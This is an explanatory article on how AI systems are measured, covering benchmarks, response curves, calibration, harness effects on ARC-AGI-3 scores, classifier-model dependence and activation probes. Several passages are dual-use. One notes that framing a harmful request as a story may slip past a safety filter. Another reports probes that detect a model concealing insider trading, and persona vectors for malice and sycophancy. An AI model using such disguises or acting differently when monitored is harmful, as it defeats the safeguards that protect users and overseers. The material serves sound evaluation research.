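# Measuring AI systems: how attributes are estimated and used to explain and predict behaviour

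## What it means to measure an AI system

AI measurement means estimating properties of artificial intelligence systems, mostly from how they behave on tests, to explain what a system has done and predict what it will do next. These properties include the error rate of a face-recognition program, the skill of a language model (a program that produces text) at reasoning about quantities, and the same model's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes. Developers use the results to decide whether a system is ready, buyers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge risks. The methods come from software testing, psychology and metrology, the science of measurement. People in the field still disagree about how much of the current work counts as measurement.

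The result of an AI evaluation is typically a percentage. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) discuss DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. They point out that nobody can use this score to make an informed guess about whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even if they know the problem is very easy or very hard. The score is also a poor guide to performance on other mathematics benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them). The percentage describes how one model did on one set of questions. Whether it also counts as a measurement of the model depends on what measuring is.

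### The definition, clause by clause

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues define AI measurement as "any activity that estimates attributes as measures". Their definition, from the entry *Evaluation* in the handbook of TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI, is wide enough for the whole field. It covers attributes of an AI system or of some of its components, estimated either in the abstract or for a particular context of operation. They add that well-estimated attributes can help to explain and predict how the system behaves.

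The word "activity" covers more than tests. Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014), a lecture text he later replaced with a journal article, distinguishes white-box evaluation, where an analyst derives a program's performance from its code, from black-box evaluation, where the evaluator can observe only the program's behaviour. White-box analysis can settle a question completely. For example, Jonathan Schaeffer solved draughts, so an analyst can determine whether a draughts program plays optimally. This becomes difficult or impossible with complex systems, so most AI measurement now relies on behaviour.

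The word "estimates" means that the result is an inference and can be wrong. An evaluator can simply count how many textbook questions on linear algebra a system answers correctly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts that count with "mathematical reasoning", which is a construct, an abstract concept that researchers can measure only through proxies such as varied problem sets and expert assessments. The problem of construct validity is whether those proxies capture the construct. Truong and Koyejo base their whole textbook, *AI Measurement Science* (last updated June 2026), on the distinction between what is observed and what is inferred. For them, evaluation means inferring latent properties, which nobody observes directly, from observed responses, so much of the work remains after someone has computed a score.

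The evaluator infers an attribute, which is a property of the subject (the thing under test). On this point TAILOR's definition of measurement is more demanding than some others in use. The glossary in *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a workshop draft from the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a metric as a function from a system's outputs to numbers or categories, and a measurement as the application of a metric to a system by a formally described method. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% is a measurement under NIST's definition, but under TAILOR's it is one only if it estimates some property of the model. The NIST draft does commit the agency to specifying the property in each case, but its glossary doesn't include this in the definition. Much of the disagreement over whether current practice measures real properties or summarises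 test results comes from this difference.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) contrasts AI attributes with length and temperature, whose measurement rests on well-established axioms. The attributes that people want to measure in AI (capability, fairness, robustness, interpretability) overlap and often lack a good definition, and there is little theory about how to combine or even order them. Perrier concludes that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales that evaluators choose, and takes this as a reason to develop a formal theory of AI measurement rather than give up on measuring. The conclusion is still in some tension with the idea that an attribute exists in the system independently of how evaluators measure it.

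Evaluators have mostly measured capabilities, meaning what a subject can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities too, meaning what a subject tends to do. To show why both matter, it gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion. Capabilities and propensities both seem to be dispositions, properties defined by what would happen under given conditions. The phrase "as measures" adds that the estimate takes a value on some scale, and the type of scale determines how much one can do with that value.

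The attributes may belong to a whole system or to a component. A bare language model is a different subject from a customer-service product that wraps the model in instructions, a search tool and a filter, so a result for one is at best indirect evidence about the other. Subjects also change over time. Perrier notes that in classical measurement, repeated readings of an unchanged object should agree, whereas developers keep retraining AI systems and the change may not be visible from outside. Two evaluators can then get different values without either making a mistake.

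The definition covers estimates "in the abstract", such as how good a model is at arithmetic in general, and estimates in a context of operation, such as how often the same model gets totals wrong on one firm's invoices when the firm's staff check them. Neither kind of estimate can be inferred from the other without further assumptions.

The last clause of the definition gives the purpose. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a system that has four abilities, with values 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 of them. These values predict failure and explain it, since the task requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. One can also ask what would happen if the system improved in that ability, or if someone rewrote the task to demand less of it. A percentage score alone does not support this kind of analysis. The clause is conditional, though ("if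 well estimated"), and a value that neither explains nor predicts anything would not meet the definition's standard.

### Testing, verifying, validating, judging

The TAILOR entry lists assessment, testing and measurement as synonyms of evaluation. Engineers who write standards need finer distinctions, and NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard, draws them. Evaluation is its broadest term and means using a documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is evaluation by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, such as counting the inputs in a dataset for which a system gives the canonical response. Verification is evaluation against a specification, while validation is evaluation against an intended use, which requires knowing the user and the setting.

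Suppose a hospital orders a program that turns dictated notes into text. An engineer tries it on 500 recorded dictations, and it gets 4% of the words wrong. This procedure is a test, and the 4% is an estimate of an attribute, the program's error rate on similar dictations. The contract allowed 5%, so the program passes verification. Then the hospital notices that most of the errors are in drug names, and the program fails validation. Someone still has to decide whether the program is worth having, given what typists cost and how often they make mistakes. That judgement of worth is evaluation in the everyday sense. Two hospitals could accept the same 4% estimate and reach opposite judgements.

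Of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, verification is the hardest to apply to AI. Conventional software usually comes with a written specification, but according to the TAILOR entry, many AI systems have none. Their developers instead convey what they want through examples, a function for the system to optimise, or feedback from users. NIST adds that large models generally cannot be formally verified, and that results will often take the form of tendencies or likelihoods. Without a specification to check against, evaluators have to rely more on estimates of what the system can do and tends to do. The definitions of the four terms are also still open. They were the first item on which NIST invited comment when it published a draft framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026.

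### From the imitation game to capabilities

In 1950 Alan Turing described the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hernández-Orallo reads the game as a philosophical device that formed part of Turing's reply to nine objections against machine intelligence, and says later readers mistook it for an actual test. The Loebner Prize began staging it as a yearly contest in 1991. A similar event at the Royal Society in London drew wide publicity in 2014, though Hernández-Orallo considers its results hardly different from earlier ones.

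Working researchers mostly measured whether machines could perform particular tasks, following Marvin Minsky's description of AI as getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Hernández-Orallo calls this tradition task-oriented evaluation and writes of it, "Clearly, we measure performance, and not intelligence." He adds that one could credit the team behind Deep Blue, more than the chess computer itself, with defeating Garry Kasparov, since so much of the knowledge in such systems comes from their designers.

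The usual summary in this tradition is an average. Write *R*(π, μ) for the result of system π on item μ (an item is one question or task). The average performance of π over a set of items *M* is then

Φ(π, *M*, *p*) = Σ *p*(μ) · E[*R*(π, μ)]

where the sum runs over the items in *M*, E[ ] is the expected result, since both system and scoring may vary from run to run, and *p*(μ) is the weight of each item. One can also report the worst result or the best. The weights *p* are easy to overlook, and without them the average has no definite value. Hernández-Orallo remarks that researchers who pick the problems for testing their own method can bias *p* so far that their "average" is really a best case.

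Shared benchmarks remedy that by fixing the items for everyone. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, was one such benchmark for image recognition, and the website Papers With Code charted the accuracy of successive systems on it from 2011 to 2022. But a fixed benchmark encourages specialisation, which the TAILOR entry compares to teaching to the test. It describes a cycle in which researchers fit their systems to a new benchmark, scores rise sharply without a matching gain on the general task, and somebody has to build a harder benchmark.

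Hernández-Orallo proposed, in the 2014 lecture and the 2017 journal article that grew out of it, that the method of evaluation should match the system. Evaluators should measure a specialised system's performance on its known task, but they should estimate a general system's abilities, because it will meet problems that nobody listed in advance. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes the resulting approach, capability-oriented evaluation, as measuring the latent factors that cause differences in test performance and relating each capability to the demands that a particular item places on it. An evaluator with a set of mazes would report something like maze-solving ability instead of the raw score on those mazes.

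*Just aware enough* (2026) argues that the division of labour between the two approaches does not fit existing artificial systems neatly. It adds that evaluators who treat task-level results as sufficient by default may focus on isolated successes and miss the competences that let a system cope with variation and change. If that is right, it is a reason to estimate abilities more widely than Hernández-Orallo suggested, including for some systems that look specialised.

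### Performance and capability

The TAILOR entry distinguishes performance, which depends on the distribution of test items, from capability, which does not. If an examiner fills a test with double negations, someone who can handle simple negation will score lower but can still handle simple negation.

A response curve makes this exact. It gives the probability of success as a function of the item's demand, meaning how much of the capability the item requires. The most common choice is the logistic curve:

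P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

Here *d* is the item's demand, θ is the subject's ability, and *a* is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as demand rises. When demand equals ability, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so ability is the demand level at which the subject succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, each extra level of demand divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

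Take a subject with ability 3 and slope 1, and two tests that draw on the same three kinds of item in different proportions.

| | Easy items (demand 1) | Medium items (demand 3) | Hard items (demand 5) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 50% | 12% | |
| Share of items, test A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 69% |
| Share of items, test B | 10% | 30% | 60% | 31% |

The score on test A is 0.60 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.69, and the same sum with the weights of test B gives 0.31, although the subject's ability is 3 in both cases. Conversely, a subject would need an ability of about 5.15 to score 69% on test B, so two systems can get the same percentage on two benchmarks even though their abilities differ by more than two levels.

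Zhou and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model from Meta, on 16,108 items, each rated on 18 kinds of demand. For knowledge of the natural sciences, they kept the roughly 3,800 items on which no other demand was rated higher, and fitted a logistic curve to the success rates at each level. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's ability on that scale. The model's average accuracy on the same items was 62%. They then consider repeating the 699 level-5 items 500 times. The average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at level 5 would stay the same, and so would the curve and the ability of 4.3.

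The estimated ability had to stay the same in that example, because copies of old items cannot change the success rate at their level. New items of level 5 could lower that rate, and the estimated ability with it, if they were harder for Llama in some way that the ratings miss. So although a capability is by definition independent of the mix of items, new items are needed to test whether a particular estimate is. According to the TAILOR entry, estimating capabilities is much harder than measuring performance. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. The simple logistic curve falls towards zero as demand rises, but a subject that guesses on four-option questions will still get about a quarter of them right, which is why Zhou and colleagues record how guessable each item is.

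Testing a model on more questions still measures its performance, not its capability. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the success rate over the wider population of similar questions. It uses data from 22 language models to show that generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, which includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. As a result, two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not over the population. Many evaluators report one number without making clear which accuracy they mean. Both are measures of performance in the sense used here, because generalized accuracy also depends on which population of questions is chosen.

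### How to judge a prediction

Testing whether attributes predict behaviour requires scoring the predictions. Each prediction is a probability, assigned to one item before the subject attempts it. Predictions can be good in two largely unrelated ways.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Calibration is how closely the forecasts match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, the subject succeeds on about 70% of the items with a forecast of 70%. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the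 average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items.

On test A, a forecaster that knows only the subject's average assigns 69% to every item. The subject succeeds on 69% of them, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But it gives successes and failures the same forecast, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and it can't help anyone decide which items to hand over to the system. A forecaster that uses the response curve assigns 88%, 50% or 12% depending on the item's demand. It is just as well calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.8.

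On test B, the success rate is 31%, so the constant forecast of 69% has an ECE of 0.38, while the forecasts from the curve remain calibrated and keep their AUROC of about 0.8. Zhou and colleagues found the corresponding weakness in real data, where average accuracy is a well-calibrated predictor only for items from the distribution that produced it. Forecasts can also discriminate well without being calibrated. Halving all the forecasts from the curve on test A leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the items is the same, but raises the ECE to about 0.35.

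An AUROC depends on the items as well as the forecaster. If every item on a test has demand 3, the curve gives each one a 50% chance of success and scores 0.5, even if the estimate of ability is correct. A forecaster can also predict success without explaining it. Researchers can train a separate model to forecast success from the text of each question, but Zhou and colleagues observe that the features such a model relies on are hard to interpret and usually extrapolate poorly to new kinds of task.

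### Why institutions want measurements

NIST has measured AI systems since the late 1960s, beginning with automated fingerprint identification. Its 2021 draft argues for more measurement because organisations had deployed systems in consequential settings without measuring crucial properties, and had then abandoned some of them, at a cost, when problems appeared. The draft also rules out any single metric for all of AI. The American government's AI Action Plan charges NIST with leading the development of a science of measuring and evaluating AI models, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does part of that work. In November 2024 the centre also founded an international network on AI measurement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists its ten members, which include the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya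 and the European Union. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data developers cannot see because, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, benchmark questions get into training data and inflate scores. Regulators, buyers and developers all need to interpret measurements in the same way, but often they are not even told what a number refers to. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote for the centre, says that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and that developers' claims about a capability such as mathematical reasoning often rest on a benchmark that measured only accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

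## Choosing what to measure: models, components and whole systems

A score can leave unclear which system was measured, as well as which attribute. Testing a language model requires deciding how to run it: what instructions it gets, how long it may work, what it can remember and which tools it has. A result such as "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%" names only the model, but the score describes the model together with those decisions. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, give four reasons for thinking that benchmarks fail as measurements, one of which is that evaluators don't know which system they are measuring.

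Their standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a wine glass. The glass is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough, and they count this as an intrinsic feature of the glass. If someone packs the glass in a padded box and drops it from a table, the glass may survive. It is still as fragile as before, but the boxed glass is tougher than the glass alone. A removal firm cares what fall would break the boxed glass, while a dinner guest cares what fall would break the bare one. Both figures can be correct, but the boxed figure would be misleading if published as a fact about the glass itself. Similarly, a safety filter can keep a language model's harmful answer from the user without making the model any less likely to produce one.

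### From base model to product

The simplest whole model that evaluators test is a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Most published scores are for a later version trained to act as an assistant, run with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and sampling settings. One common setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each word is. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much private reasoning the model produces before it answers. Tests also use a harness, the software around the model that includes prompts, tools, memory and scoring. Commercial products add filters as well. The broadest subject is a person working with the system, which researchers study in trials comparing people with and without AI assistance.

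Perrier arranges what can be measured in layers, from the physical hardware to the social setting. He expects the methods to differ between layers. In his view, readings of a circuit can follow the practice of metrology, while claims that a model schemes or colludes need methods closer to those of psychology.

The evaluator partly decides what counts as the subject of a measurement. Voudouris and colleagues describe measurement as holding the system fixed while varying features of its context, which can include the available tools and the time for deliberation. On that view, a model with a calculator and the same model without one are a single subject in two conditions. A buyer who can only get the model with the calculator attached would more naturally treat the pair as the subject. Either description works as long as the evaluator records the same facts, but the choice affects which results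 the evaluator can compare. An evaluator who treats the calculator as a condition needs results both with and without it to make a claim about the model in general.

### One model, two scores

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², with a ceiling of 1, so an AI system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model tested scored below 1%.

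Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for a new model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. The model and the set of games were the same. Those two figures are the best from each harness, and they come from different reasoning-effort settings. Broken down by effort setting, the scores were:

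| Effort setting | Provider Adapter | Standard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.7% | 35.2% | 61.5 |
| low | 98.0% | 17.5% | 80.5 |
| medium | 98.4% | 38.6% | 59.8 |
| high | 99.9% | 54.8% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 98.4% | 59.3% | 39.1 |
| max | 98.6% | 62.7% | 35.9 |

At the same effort setting, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, by margins ranging from about 36 points at "max" to over 80 at "low". The adapter run also cost less at every setting, for example $17,332 against $26,098 at "max". Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter, so how much extra reasoning improves Astra's score depends on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34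 points. ARC Prize uses single runs rather than averages, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% is too small to support much of a conclusion, and chance may have contributed to "none" beating "low" in the Standard harness. But chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between harnesses, which is large in all six rows.

In the Standard harness, Astra could carry only the notes it wrote for itself from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long session to make room for more.

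OpenAI had already tested these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's low score to the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

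The 62.7% score measures Astra at maximum effort, working from its own notes through an interface that is the same for every developer's models. The 99.9% score measures Astra at high effort together with OpenAI's system for managing its memory. ARC Prize reports both and considers the Standard harness the better basis for comparing models. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently, should be able to solve the games under those minimal conditions. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products.

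The adapter score is clearly more relevant for someone deciding whether to use Astra in those products. For comparing models, the case is less clear, because the same interface can handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. Comparing models with people raises a similar problem. Human players in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. In that respect, the adapter seems closer than the Standard harness to the conditions people played under.

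If each developer supplies its own memory system, a difference between two scores may come from the memory systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, acknowledged "a potential parity issue". He accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, provided that the report states the settings and the cost, but not harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

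An earlier experiment with Duke University supports that rule. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game in a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The 97.1% was evidently due in large part to the work of whoever wrote the harness. Tools that a model makes for itself are harder to classify. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. In one maze game, Astra wrote its own programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That seems right even though the model wrote many of the tools, because it could not have run them without the sandbox.

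Many readers never learned which harness was involved. TNW recounts that the widely shared comparison, which it had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, but readers of the popular comparison would have credited the new model with the effect of the new memory system as well.

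ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and in November 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Compared with Astra's 99.9%, these scores suggest that other models have roughly matched it, but compared with its 62.7%, they suggest another large improvement within two or three months. The right comparison depends on the harness used for each score.

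### Filters, retrievers and graders

Safety filters, like memory, can change a ranking. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, covers GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026. Each model worked in its developer's own harness where possible. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus and Astra, and that Astra ranks first without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the filters were active. It also attributes Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters.

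The original ranking fairly describes the products as customers would meet them, but it is weak evidence about which underlying model is most capable. The revised ranking doesn't establish that either, because dropping three fields removes the filters' effect but also changes the set of tasks, and Astra may be better at the remaining eight. Running the original tasks with the filters off would separate the two explanations.

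When evaluators can't test a whole product, they may try to work out its behaviour from measurements of its parts. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests, and a safety classifier (a program that sorts requests into harmful and harmless) catches 90% of the same requests. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model complies and the classifier misses the request. It is tempting to multiply 20% by the 10% that the classifier misses, and conclude that 2% get through. But the correct formula is

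P(harmful answer gets through) = P(model complies) × P(classifier misses, given that the model complies)

and the second factor is 10% only if the two kinds of failure are independent. Suppose instead that the classifier catches just 60% of the requests that the model complies with. Then 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% get through, four times as many. For 1,000 harmful requests, the counts would be:

| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
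|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Model refuses | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both component measurements are still correct. The model complies with 200 requests in 1,000 and the classifier catches 900. These figures alone show only that the share that gets through is between 0% and 10%. It is 0% if the classifier catches every request that the model would have answered, and 10% if the model complies with every request that the classifier misses.

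Dependence of this sort is likely, because a disguise that gets a request past the classifier, such as asking for instructions as part of a story, may also get the model to answer. Dependence also affects whether improving one component makes the product safer. Retraining the classifier to catch the 20 missed requests in the bottom row would raise its catch rate from 90% to 92%, but the product would be no safer, because the model was already refusing those requests.

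An evaluator can get the missing number by running the classifier on the requests that the model complied with, or by testing the whole product and counting what gets through. The end-to-end test gives the 8% directly, but it doesn't show which part to repair, so the component measurements are still worth keeping.

A retriever, which searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model, creates the same problem in a milder form. Suppose it finds the right document for 80% of questions, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time with the right document and 30% of the time without it. The expected success rate is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 78%. But the 30% may be too high if the evaluator measured it by withholding the document on ordinary questions. The questions on which the retriever fails may be more obscure, and the model is also less likely to answer those from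 memory. If it answers only 5% of them correctly, the system's expected success rate is 73%.

Graders are programs that mark answers, and increasingly they are language models too. A grader is part of the measuring instrument when it marks a test, but part of the system being measured when a product uses it to pick one of several drafted answers. In both cases, its accuracy depends on which model's answers it marks. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and a grader accepts 95% of right answers from both. If it accepts 10% of the first model's wrong answers, that model's reported score is 52.5%. If the second model's mistakes are more convincing and the grader accepts 30% of them, its score is 62.5%. An evaluator who had checked the grader only on the first model's answers would report a ten-point difference between two equally accurate models.

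### Measuring inside the model

Components can also be internal parts of the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Researchers can try to read a property from these numbers instead of inferring it from what the model writes. The simplest instrument is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. For example, researchers could use a probe to test whether a model's activations carry information about whether a customer's message is angry.

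1. They run 4,000 messages through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the last word of each message. In a medium-sized model this might give 4,096 numbers per message, written together as *h*.
2. People label each message as angry or not.
3. The researchers fit the probe on 3,000 of the messages. It has the form P(angry) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))), where *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. Only *w* and *b* change during fitting. The language model stays as it was.
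4. They test the probe on the other 1,000 messages. This step is essential, because with more numbers per message than messages, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin. Messages from a different company make a harder test, since the probe may have picked up one company's turns of phrase.
5. They compare the result with a control task, an idea from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each possible last word an arbitrary label, which it keeps throughout, and train a second probe to predict those labels. If the probes score 94% on anger and 91% on the arbitrary labels, the first result may owe more to the probe's power to memorise than to anything the model represents. A control score of 55% would make the 94% more informative.
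6. Finally, they intervene. They might subtract from *h* the part that lies along *w*, so that the probe gives the same output for every message, then let the model continue from the altered activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

The last step matters because a model may not use everything that a probe can find. Early layers can pass on information from the text that later layers don't use. Imagine a model that sends messages to the right department and whose activations are just two numbers, one recording whether the message is angry and the other whether it concerns a bill. If the later layers use only the second number, a probe can read anger from the first with perfect accuracy, but setting that number to zero would not redirect any messages. Elazar and colleagues tested this on a language model in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by removing grammatical properties from its activations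 and checking how well it could still predict words. How accurately a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

An intervention that changes the activations enough can push the model into states that no ordinary text would produce, and damage its output for reasons unrelated to the property being studied. Also, if adding a direction to the activations makes the model's replies angrier, this shows only that the direction can affect behaviour, not that it normally does.

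Some internal measures predict behaviour. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied three traits in two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. The traits were malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they instructed the model to show it in some runs and avoid it in others, averaged the activations over the replies in each case, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. They then gave the model prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the activations lay along that direction at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A second language model scored the replies for the trait. The correlation between the measurement along the direction and the trait score was between 0.75 and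 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

That is a real forecast, but much of the correlation came from telling apart prompts that openly encouraged or discouraged the trait, which an evaluator could do by reading them. The correlation was weaker within one type of prompt. The result for further training is more useful. The researchers trained the models on a range of datasets, some of which brought out unintended traits, and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between the shift along each direction and the change in behaviour. Adding the direction to the activations also made the models show the trait, which is some evidence that the direction has a causal effect on behaviour.

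In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest replies. They then tested the probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading. The AUROC for separating deceptive replies from honest ones was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. It classified replies the model had already produced, so it detected deception rather than forecasting it. The researchers still judged its performance insufficient for a robust defence. If a probe is used as a monitor alongside other safeguards, the share of deceptive replies that the whole system catches also depends on how often the safeguards miss the same ones.

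## Capabilities and propensities as dispositions, and what they explain

A probe reads a property from a model's current internal states, but most claims about capability concern what a model would do in situations that nobody has tried yet. Voudouris and colleagues therefore class capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass, rather than as directly observable properties such as colour.

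On the dispositional account, a disposition needs a causal basis, meaning properties of the system that combine with properties of the situation to produce the behaviour. A glass breaks because of its material and the force of the blow, and a language model responds as it does because of its architecture, its parameters and the question it receives. Dispositions also come in degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another even if nobody has tested the two under identical conditions. The causal basis matters most, because without it a disposition would be just a statistical regularity.

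They write the quantity to be estimated as

p(*v* | π, θ)

where *v* is a behaviour, such as giving the right answer, π stands for the features of the situation, and θ stands for the properties of the system that interact with them. The evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π, and records how often *v* occurs. The logistic curve described earlier is the simplest case, in which π is a single demand and θ is a single ability.

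Capabilities and propensities both fit this formula, but they depend on different parts of π. A capability varies with demands, the features that make a behaviour harder to carry out, such as the number of weaknesses a hacker has to chain together. A propensity varies with incentives, the features that make the system more or less inclined to attempt the behaviour, such as a user's claim to have a good reason or signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. Voudouris and colleagues regard the two as conceptually independent, though one change to a situation can affect both. For example, a user's statement that a patient needs an answer within a minute is an incentive, and the task also becomes more demanding if the harness cuts the model off after that minute.

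### From arithmetic problems to a response curve

Their procedure has four steps, which they illustrate with multi-step arithmetic.

1. Define the subject. Here it could be a bare model without a calculator.
2. Hypothesise which features of the situation cause success or failure. They suggest the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying.
3. Turn those features into variables that the evaluator can measure before the test, without looking at how any system performs.
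4. Vary the features systematically, repeat the runs, and estimate how the probability of a correct answer changes.

Step 4 takes some care because adding longer numbers usually involves more carrying, so an evaluator who picks sums at random won't know whether length or carrying caused the failures. The sums 4444 + 3333 and 4567 + 3789 both have four-digit numbers, but the first needs no carries and the second needs three. Comparing many such pairs isolates the effect of carrying.

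The result is a curve, or a surface if there are several features. An evaluator can shorten it to one indicator, such as the highest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. Suppose two models take a test with equal numbers of four kinds of problem:

| | Few steps, short numbers | Few steps, long numbers | Many steps, short numbers | Many steps, long numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
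| Model A | 95% | 90% | 35% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Model B | 95% | 35% | 90% | 30% | 62.5% |

Models A and B have the same average, but A has trouble with problems that have many steps, and B with problems that have long numbers. A calculator that handles one operation at a time would probably help B a lot and A very little.

Voudouris and colleagues compare an example score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, to an odd way of taking the temperature of a cup of tea. Someone who knows nothing about thermal expansion dips eight things into the tea: some tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. In five of the eight cases, the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches, so the experimenter records the tea's temperature as 62.5%. This number rises when the tea is hotter, but it also depends on which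 objects are used, and there is no basis for extending the scale to anything hotter than those objects can register.

The analogy is a little unfair to benchmarks, since one could still use the same eight objects to put several cups of tea in roughly the right order. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks were built for ranking, but object to treating the score as the amount of some property. They also admit that their alternative lacks a mature theory of which features make problems difficult for language models. They consider developing one the main scientific work still to do, and point out that early researchers in thermometry made progress with mistaken theories of heat because they stated their assumptions and could correct them.

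### Refusals and unusual prompts

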